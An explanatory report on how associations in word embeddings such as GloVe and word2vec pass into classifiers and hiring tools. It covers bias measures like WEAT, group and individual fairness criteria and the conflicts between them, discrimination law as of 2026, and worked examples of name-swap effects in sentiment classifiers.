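# How biases in word embeddings reach the systems built on them and produce unequal treatment

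## Word embeddings and the associations they learn

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred of them. Such a list is called a vector, and software can do arithmetic on it that it cannot do on a word like "nurse". Many programs that sort documents, rank search results or match applicants to vacancies therefore begin by turning words into vectors. A training algorithm derives the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, and they reflect regularities in that text, including some that concern women and men, ethnic groups, or the young and the old. Researchers have measured such associations in embeddings since about 2016, and the practical worry is that these associations affect how a finished system treats people.

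### From neighbouring words to nearby vectors

The raw material is co-occurrence: how often two words appear within a few words of each other. The best-known training methods are word2vec, which a team led by Tomas Mikolov released in 2013, and GloVe, from Stanford University. Both learn exclusively from these pairwise counts, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) points out. Raw counts favour common words, since almost everything turns up near "the", so the useful quantity is how far a pair exceeds chance. Its usual form is pointwise mutual information:

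PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. A pair scores 0 if it appears together as often as chance predicts, and above 0 if it appears together more often. Training adjusts the vectors so that their inner products (multiply the two lists position by position, then add up) come close to values like these. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, summarise earlier findings that the common variant of word2vec implicitly reproduces PMI shifted by a constant and that GloVe reproduces the logarithm of the co-occurrence counts.

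The vectors are far too short to store every pair of words separately. One widely used GloVe embedding, trained on 840 billion words of web text, covers 2.2 million distinct word forms with 300 numbers for each. The algorithm has to compress, and this gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. "Nurse" and "midwife" can get similar vectors without ever appearing in the same sentence, as long as both appear near words like "ward", "patient" and "shift".

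This indirectness matters for social associations. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) observes that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention the exception and leave the expected case unsaid. Counting word pairs alone would therefore associate nursing with men. In the embedding, "nurse" is nonetheless closer to "female", because the other words it appears with outweigh that one phrase. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why the regular offset between pairs such as "king" and "queen" persists even when the co-occurrences of those pairs are removed from the data. An editor could not remove such an association by deleting a handful of sentences.

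### Measuring closeness

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction: it is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

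In an invented embedding with two numbers per word, "she" is at (4, 3), "he" at (−3, 4), "nurse" at (3, 4) and "engineer" at (0, 5). Each vector has length 5. The inner product of "nurse" and "she" is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. The cosine of "nurse" and "he" is (−9 + 16)/25, or 0.28. "Engineer" has a cosine of 0.60 with "she" and 0.80 with "he". Real embeddings use the same arithmetic with 300 or more numbers per word, and the differences between the cosines are usually much smaller.

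This procedure does not separate meaning from stereotype. "Queen" lies near "she" by definition, and "nurse" lies near "she" because of who does nursing and how people write about it, but the algorithm receives both only as patterns in which words occur together. Many of these patterns are accurate. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared the gender association of 50 occupation words in GloVe with the share of women in those occupations in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) showed that similar measurements track the wealth of countries and the prices of car brands. An embedding is useful because it learns such facts without anyone labelling them, but it learns prejudice through the same process.

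Gender associations in word embeddings come mainly from the corpus, but training can strengthen some of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in a word2vec embedding with the association that the corpus would predict. For most words, training made no difference on average, but it strengthened the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and for words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition.

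### The gender direction

Earlier research had shown that differences between word vectors can represent relationships between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is roughly "king" minus "queen", so a program can solve analogies by subtracting vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this method to a popular word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles, and it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

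To go beyond single examples, they used a program to find pairs of words whose vectors differ in nearly the same direction as those of "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 resulting analogies. At least half of the workers found 72 of the analogies appropriate, such as queen–king, and at least half saw a gender stereotype in 29, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

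They then took ten gendered pairs (she–he, woman–man, Mary–John and so on), computed the difference vector for each, and extracted the one direction that best accounts for the variation among them, called the gender direction. The inner product of a word's vector with this direction gives the word's position on a line from male to female. When occupations are ranked on the simpler she–he line, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" are at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" are at the male end. The ordering was much the same in a GloVe embedding of web pages (a rank correlation of 0.81), so it does not come from one newspaper archive or one algorithm.

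Across 327 occupation words, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation word has a modest gender association, and the striking examples come from the extremes. Gender also affects the distances between words that seem unrelated to it. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and by a measure Bolukbasi and colleagues devised, gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They proposed subtracting the gender direction from words that ought to be neutral.

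The famous analogies are weaker evidence of bias than they look. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the usual code cannot return any of the three input words as an answer. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", it cannot answer "doctor", whatever the vectors are. When this restriction was removed, the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor" and, in another analogy, from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

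That does not show that the embedding is unbiased, however. Lifting the ban also cut accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program now returned its input words, answering, for example, that man is to king as woman is to king. A method that tends to return its own input provides weak evidence for or against bias. Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings do encode human biases, but that analogies are the wrong tool for finding them.

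### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues built a different instrument, modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test people sort words into paired categories, and faster sorting of, say, flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words counts as a sign of association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. It needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y (male and female names, for instance), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (career words and family words). The association of a single word w is a difference of two averages:

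s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

With "she" as the only word in A and "he" as the only word in B, the invented "nurse" above scores 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68 and "engineer" scores 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The test statistic adds up these scores over each target set and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

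To judge significance, one divides the target words into two equal halves in every possible way and computes the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one. The effect size is

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

In the GloVe embedding of web text, male names were more closely associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Names common among European Americans were more closely associated with pleasant words than names common among African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. The same comparison between flowers and insects gave 1.50. Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 otherwise identical résumés, and applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely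 to be offered an interview. Those names gave an effect size of 1.50. This shows that the names differ in how pleasant their associations are in ordinary text, but not that any hiring software acts on the difference.

Psychologists' convention that 0.8 is a large effect does not apply here, because the "subjects" are words and not people. Ethayarajh and colleagues raised a more serious objection. If each target set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. In the invented example, the scores for nurse and engineer are 0.88 apart and their standard deviation is 0.44, but any two words would give the same ratio. By changing the attribute words, they could make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" (using "masculine" and "feminine") or significantly more female (using "man" and "woman"). They also proved that a neutral word can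 be measured as biased when one attribute word is more frequent in the corpus than the other.

The original tests avoid the degenerate case because they used at least six words in every set, and mostly eight or more. Even so, a large d means that two groups of words hardly overlap in their associations, though the gap in cosines may be only a few hundredths.

Rozado projected 3,623 positive and negative words onto gender axes in seven pretrained embeddings, and in most of them the positive words leaned mildly towards the female end. Most also associated negative words with given names popular among African Americans. An embedding can link women with both pleasant words and low-status jobs, and which link matters depends on what a system does with the vectors. Rozado doubts that one word, "bias", should cover associations with such different causes. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate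 with Application Bias* (2020) recounts how WEAT began as an indicator that text contains human-like associations and how researchers later repurposed it as a predictor, but its use as a predictor needs separate evidence.

### Static, contextual and text embeddings

All of these measurements come from static embeddings, such as word2vec, GloVe and the later fastText, which assign each word one fixed vector. Their weakness is that "grandfather" the relative and "grandfather" the verb, meaning to exempt someone from a new regulation, share the same vector. Contextual embeddings, such as those from Google's 2018 model BERT, compute a word's vector from the surrounding words, so the two uses get different vectors. A text embedding is one vector for a whole sentence or document. Averaging static word vectors is the method that takes the least computation. Stronger text embedding models are contextual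 models trained further to place related texts close together and unrelated texts further apart.

*StaRSE* (Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues, 2026) lists semantic search, clustering, duplicate removal, recommendation and document retrieval for chatbots among the standard uses of text embeddings. Large language models can now do many of these jobs directly, but they cost much more to run. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best language model scored 77.6 and cost $154 for one run of the tasks, while the best embedding model scored 77.2 and cost 11 cents. The language models were clearly better at retrieval that requires reasoning, and the embedding models at classification. Given the difference in cost, systems that process applications or documents in bulk are likely to keep using embeddings.

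Static vectors are still used where speed or memory matters most. Malashenko and colleagues built a static encoder for Russian sentences that takes up 11 megabytes and needs 0.08 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.43 milliseconds for the contextual model closest to it in quality. Developers also filter training text for language models with FastText classifiers, which average fixed word vectors and pass the result to a simple linear model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such classifiers for topic and quality, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that one ran about 90 times faster than the BERT model it replaced. Static vectors have less to offer where only quality matters. In *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026), they did not improve a search system that already had better components.

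### From corpus to decision

A downstream system is any classifier, ranker or other application that takes embeddings as input. Several stages separate the corpus from a decision about a person, and each stage can preserve, strengthen, weaken or introduce an association.

1. The corpus supplies the associations, accurate and prejudiced alike.
2. The embedding compresses them into vectors. Developers may leave it frozen, that is, unchanged, or adjust it by further training on the task at hand, which is called fine-tuning.
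3. The task data are labelled examples of the job to be done, such as past applications with the recruiters' verdicts. They bring imbalances of their own.
4. A trained model or a similarity score turns vectors into a number. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes both routes in a standard benchmark: for classification, developers train a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on labelled vectors, and for judging whether two texts match they simply take the cosine. The second route can skip the task data altogether, so that the embedding alone determines the score.
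5. A threshold or cut-off turns the number into a category, for instance "score above 0.7" or "the first twenty on the list". A difference of 0.01 between two applicants changes nothing if both clear the bar, and everything if the bar falls between them.
6. The decision follows, by a person or automatically: an interview, a place on the first page of results, a deleted comment.

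## What counts as unequal treatment

Suppose an employer's software turns every application into a vector, scores it, and forwards the applications above a cut-off to a recruiter. It forwards fewer applications from women than from men. Some people would call this unfair. Others would first ask how many of the women and men could do the job, or whether the same application would have passed under a man's name. Researchers have expressed each of these views as a formula, and the same system often counts as fair under one formula and unfair under another.

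### Criteria that compare groups

In the formulas below, A is the group an applicant belongs to, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the system selects the applicant. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system selects. Any further condition after the bar restricts the calculation to group members who meet it.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups:

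P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A screener meets demographic parity if it forwards the same share of each group, say 20% of the women and 20% of the men, whatever their applications contain. This is the easiest criterion to check because it doesn't require knowing who is qualified. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised earlier. First, a system can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which may happen unintentionally if the training data contain few examples of the second group. Second, if the share of qualified people differs between the groups, even a system that makes no mistakes fails the criterion.

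The alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose, equality of opportunity, looks only at the qualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in a category whom a system correctly places in it, and the TPR gap is the difference in this rate between two groups. For software that infers occupations from biographies, the gap could be the share of female surgeons recognised as surgeons minus the share of male surgeons recognised as surgeons. An embedding that places "surgeon" close to male words might create such a gap if male words in a biography raise the score for surgery.

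Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with Y = 0, so false positive rates must match too. This matters most when the false positive itself does the harm. If a filter for abusive comments deletes harmless posts because they contain the word "gay", it has a high false positive rate for one group of writers, and its TPR would not show this.

Predictive parity starts from the people the system has selected:

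P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, where precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. If precision is lower for women, a recruiter who notices will come to trust the software's recommendations of women less. Papers use the name inconsistently, so it helps to check the formula each time. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) uses "predictive value parity" for a stricter rule that also covers rejected applicants, and some papers on language processing use "predictive parity" for equal false positive rates. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) treats predictive parity as another name for calibration, which is the corresponding rule for scores. If a score is calibrated, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified.

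### One system, several verdicts

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Group A has 50 qualified applicants, and group B has 30. The software has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 7 |
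| All selected | 45 | 31 |
| Precision | 40/45 = 0.89 | 24/31 = 0.77 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but group B's selection rate is only 31/45, or 0.69, of group A's. American agencies have long used the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This system looks discriminatory by that standard, and it also violates predictive parity.

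Better software would not help, because a flawless system would select the 50 qualified people in group A and the 30 in group B, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Equalising the selection rates by selecting 45 people from group B would mean including at least 15 who are unqualified.

All of this assumes that we know who is qualified. In practice, Y is usually a proxy, such as an earlier recruiter's decision. Suppose that 50 people in group B are qualified, but recruiters overlooked 20 of them. If the software treats those 20 like everyone else labeled "unqualified", it selects 2 of them. An auditor who uses the recruiters' labels will find a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, but the real TPR in group B is 26/50, or 0.52. Demographic parity has faults, but it does not depend on those labels.

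These criteria also cannot show why a system treats groups unequally. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they depend only on how decisions, outcomes and group membership occur together, and they prove that situations with quite different causes can produce identical statistics. In a system built on word embeddings, a gap in true positive rates alone therefore cannot show whether the source is the embedding, the task data or the cut-off. Finding the source requires an experiment that changes one of these and keeps the others the same.

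### Why the criteria conflict

The clash between equalized odds and predictive parity in the example is not an accident of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from a simple relation. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

This formula follows from counting the people in each cell of the table. For group A it gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, which matches the table. If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and TPR, their false positive rates must differ. For example, the software could raise its precision in group B to group A's level by selecting 24 qualified and 3 unqualified people from group B. The false positive rate in group B would then be 3/70, or about 0.04, compared with 0.1 in group A, and the selection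 ratio would fall to 0.6.

The result holds only if the groups differ in their share of qualified people and the system selects at least some qualified and some unqualified people. If the system never selected an unqualified person, both groups would have a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, and there would be no conflict. Equality of opportunity and predictive parity can hold together, as they do in the altered example. But under these conditions, a system cannot satisfy predictive parity and both halves of equalized odds at once.

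Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem for scores. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score for qualified people in both groups;
- the same average score for unqualified people in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates (the same share of qualified people) or if prediction is perfect. The reason fits in a few lines. Call the average score of the qualified x and that of the unqualified y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so that

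p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y = p × (1 − x + y)

If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two special cases. The theorem applies to any scoring method, including human judgement.

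Both papers arose from a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and defenders of the software replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims were correct, and they are compatible when rearrest rates differ between the groups and prediction is imperfect. Violating one criterion is therefore weak evidence that a system is badly built, unless one can explain why that criterion is the one that matters for the task.

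Calibration alone is the weakest of these guarantees. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that scores can be calibrated even when everyone in a group is given the group's average. In the example above, software that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would select all of group A and nobody from group B. Software could produce such scores from an embedding that conveyed an applicant's gender and nothing else useful.

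### Criteria that compare individuals

Averages can look fine while particular people fare badly. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues formalised in 2012, requires that similar people get similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two people in respects relevant to the task, M(x) gives the chances of each outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets of chances. If two applicants are nearly alike, their chances of an interview must be nearly alike too. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable d is hard to find. For text, the measure of similarity has to come from outside the embedding. The distance between the vectors of two applications is readily available, but it is a poor choice. If the embedding places a netball captain further from "leadership" than a rugby captain, a system that follows those distances will pass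 the test because it has inherited that association.

Counterfactual fairness, from a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues, concerns one person and an imagined alternative:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance of selection for a person with features x in group a. The right side is the chance for the same person if she had belonged to group b and everything that depends on group membership had changed too, which might include her school, her sports, or a gap in her career. Computing the right side requires a causal model of what gender or race influences, and people disagree about such models.

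Auditors often use a simpler counterfactual test, in which they change "Mary" to "John" and "she" to "he" and check whether the score moves. A change is direct evidence that the system responds to signs of gender, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the test leaves every proxy in place. A screener that received only texts without names or pronouns would pass automatically and could still infer gender from the netball team. More generally, Hardt and colleagues point out that ignoring protected attributes fails when other features predict them.

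Each of these criteria assumes a yes-or-no decision, or at least a score for each person. Search results and recruiters' shortlists are ranked, so evaluating them also requires measures that account for position.

### Kinds of harm

A TPR gap has different consequences in a hiring tool than in software that suggests photo tags. Researchers often distinguish between allocational and representational harms, a distinction that Kate Crawford drew in 2017 and that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) summarises. An allocational harm is the unjust distribution of an opportunity or resource, such as an interview or a loan. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. The system may stereotype or denigrate the group, underrepresent it or fail to recognise its members. Search results for "engineer" that show only men do representational harm even if no one loses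 a job over them. If a recruiter uses the same search to find candidates, the harm is also allocational.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on bias in language processing, found that papers seldom explain what harm they mean, who is harmed, and why it is wrong. As a result, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), papers on the same task use different notions of bias and so propose different remedies, and many treat stereotyping as a problem only because it might later affect who gets what.

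The survey's classification of methods supports the charge. Only four papers used techniques that address allocational harms, while more than 50 used techniques that address stereotyping, including the studies by Bolukbasi, Caliskan and Ethayarajh and their colleagues. Most of this literature measured associations between words, but a reader could easily take it as evidence of unequal treatment in hiring. Blodgett and colleagues still take stereotyping seriously because they consider a demeaning portrayal harmful in itself. They think researchers who study such portrayals should give that as their reason, rather than appeal to hypothetical harm to job applicants.

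### Discrimination in law

American employment law distinguishes two forms of discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who told its hiring software to mark down women's applications would clearly be doing this. The concept fits poorly when a model has learned a similar bias from its training text, because nobody decided that it should.

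Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion hostile to the doctrine, traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII even without discriminatory intent.

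Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the worked example, the ratio of 0.69 would help the applicant at the first step, though the four-fifths guideline is only a rough indicator. With 20 applicants in each group, selecting 9 from one and 6 from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. At the second step, the employer would respond with evidence that the scores predict performance. Research on correcting embeddings matters at the third step, because a different embedding with equal accuracy and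 a smaller gap may qualify as the less discriminatory alternative. The statute generally requires the applicant to identify the specific practice at fault. An applicant could rarely isolate the embedding, but the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives set no numerical threshold for that disadvantage. Treatment based on a proxy can count as direct discrimination if the proxy is closely enough tied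 to the group. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice treated the refusal to hire a woman because she was pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. Few features in a text embedding are as closely tied to a group as pregnancy is to women.

Neither legal system quite captures what troubles people about a statistically accurate association. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls the problem compounding injustice, which means taking the effects of an injustice as a reason to disadvantage its victims further. If hospitals once kept women out of surgery, texts from that period will seldom mention female surgeons, and a classifier trained on them may fail to recognise some of the women who became surgeons anyway. A hospital that now uses the classifier extends the original wrong, although it did not commit it. Hellman regards this as a reason against such a practice,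 but one that other reasons can outweigh. A measured TPR gap can show that a system disadvantages women in this way, but the claim that it compounds an injustice also needs an argument about history.

### The law on automated hiring in December 2026

The US federal government has turned against disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the change to an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared that the 1978 Uniform Guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The guidelines count a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

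The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The main example in its opinion is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Under the office's reading, disparate impact should serve only to expose probable intentional discrimination, and an employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Almost any screening software with some predictive value would meet that standard.

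In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes this. She argues that the law forbids only unjustified impact, protects people of every race and sex equally, and gives employers one of their few legal incentives to check whether automated tools measure anything relevant to the job. The worked example suggests that both sides are partly right. An employer who looks only at the ratio of 0.69 has a motive to adjust results by group, but the business-necessity step exists to allow an accurate system.

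Other agencies have followed the Justice Department. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The statute is unchanged, however. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not abolish private lawsuits or claims under state law.

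The best-known private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He contends that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024, the court accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its product. Sellers reported in June 2026 that a federal judge had again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The refusal allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that they are true. The allegations concern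 the results of screening, so the case is not evidence about word embeddings in particular.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates the tools directly. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring decisions only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity or, for tools that produce scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.69 would have to publish it but would not violate this law. The audit also does not require data on who was qualified, so it cannot reveal a TPR gap.

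The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Makers of such software will have to examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign someone to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 to delay these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance. Until December 2027, a European applicant who suspects that software has treated her unequally must rely mainly on the older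 rules on discrimination and data protection.

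## How a text classifier turns word associations into different scores

The formulas and laws above start from a system's output (who passed, who failed, and with what score). This section traces how an association between words reaches that output in the simplest system that uses an embedding, a logistic regression on the average of a text's word vectors. People build real classifiers this way, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

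### What happens when one name replaces another

Suppose a text has n words, with vectors v₁ to vₙ. The classifier computes

z = w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n + c

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each position in the vectors, and c is a constant. Training sets both so that texts labeled 1 get a high z and texts labeled 0 get a low one. The second line converts z, known as the log odds, into a probability.

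The inner product of w with an average equals the average of the separate inner products. In effect, then, the classifier gives every word its own score, w · v, and averages the scores. If name b replaces name a and nothing else changes, the other words cancel out:

z_a − z_b = w · (v_a − v_b) / n

Suppose a ten-word text contains either name a, which scores 2, or name b, which scores −3, and everything else adds up to zero. With name a, z is 2/10 = 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. With name b, z is −3/10 = −0.3 and the probability is 0.43. If the threshold is 0.5, the text passes with name a and fails with name b.

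The embedding determines the difference between two names' vectors, v_a − v_b, and training on the task labels determines the classifier's weights, w. The difference affects the score only to the extent that it lies along w. Even if an embedding places one group's names much closer to pleasant words, this may have no effect on the scores of a classifier that separates invoices from receipts.

The WEAT association of a name with pleasant rather than unpleasant words is the inner product of the name's vector and the difference between the average pleasant and average unpleasant vectors, with every word vector first scaled to length 1. A sentiment classifier judges whether a text is positive or negative. If it is trained to separate positive from negative words, its weight vector w will usually point in roughly the same direction as that difference.

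Swapping the same two names has less effect in a longer text. In a text of 200 words, it would change z by 0.025 instead of 0.5, and the probability by less than 0.01. A pronoun that occurs twelve times has twelve times the effect of one that occurs once. With c = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, swapping the names changes the decision exactly when the other words' scores add up to between −2 and 3. That sum is usually further from zero in long texts, so fewer of them fall into this range.

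### Scores for words that nobody labelled

An older kind of classifier counts words and learns a separate weight for each. If a name never occurs in the training texts, the classifier has no weight for it, so swapping one such name for another doesn't change the score. A classifier that uses a 300-number embedding has only 300 weights, which all words share. After training on a small set of labelled texts, it can score every word in the embedding's vocabulary. This is a major reason to use pretrained embeddings, since a classifier trained on texts containing "awful" can then handle "dreadful". The classifier also scores names that the training texts contain no information about.

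*How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 ConceptNet tutorial by Robyn Speer, demonstrates this with standard components. Speer trained a logistic classifier to separate the positive and negative words in a well-known list, using a GloVe embedding of 1.9 million words. The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the listed words held back from training. It even gave the misspelling "disapointment" a strongly negative log-odds score of −8.7.

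Speer then scored whole sentences by averaging their words' scores. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and the same sentence scored 1.40 with "Heather", 0.98 with "Yvette" and −0.47 with "Shaniqua". The probability of positive sentiment was therefore 0.90 with "Emily" and 0.38 with "Shaniqua". Because the sentence has four words, the scores of the two names themselves must differ by 4 × 2.70 = 10.8, which is more than the 9.7 between "undecided" (−2.8) and "world-famous" (6.9). An invitation to get Italian food scored 2.04, and the same invitation with Mexican food scored 0.39.

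To check that these examples were not cherry-picked, Speer scored 153 names typical of white, black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people. Group membership accounted for 21% of the variation in the scores, far more than chance would produce. The labels were for ordinary sentiment words, not people, so the differences between names must come from the embedding. Adding 800 neutral words to the training data barely helped. Speer had first noticed the problem in restaurant reviews, where a similar system ranked Mexican restaurants lower than their star ratings or reviews justified. Speer attributed this to how often "Mexican" appears near "illegal" on web pages.

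Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same design into a measure. They trained a logistic classifier on the same list of sentiment words, which they assume to be unbiased, and then had it predict the probability of negative sentiment for t identity terms, such as nationalities. Dividing each probability by their total gives shares P₁ to P_t, and the measure is

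RNSB = sum of P_i × log(P_i × t) over all t terms

Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) is zero if all the terms get the same probability of being negative, and it grows as the negative predictions concentrate on a few terms. Because it uses shares, it measures only relative differences. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 for two nationalities give the same score as 0.1 and 1, although only the second pair would matter much in practice. The table lists these results alongside those of Speer, whose F-value is the ratio of variation between ethnic groups to variation within them.

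| Embedding | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-value, first names | RNSB, national origin | RNSB, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

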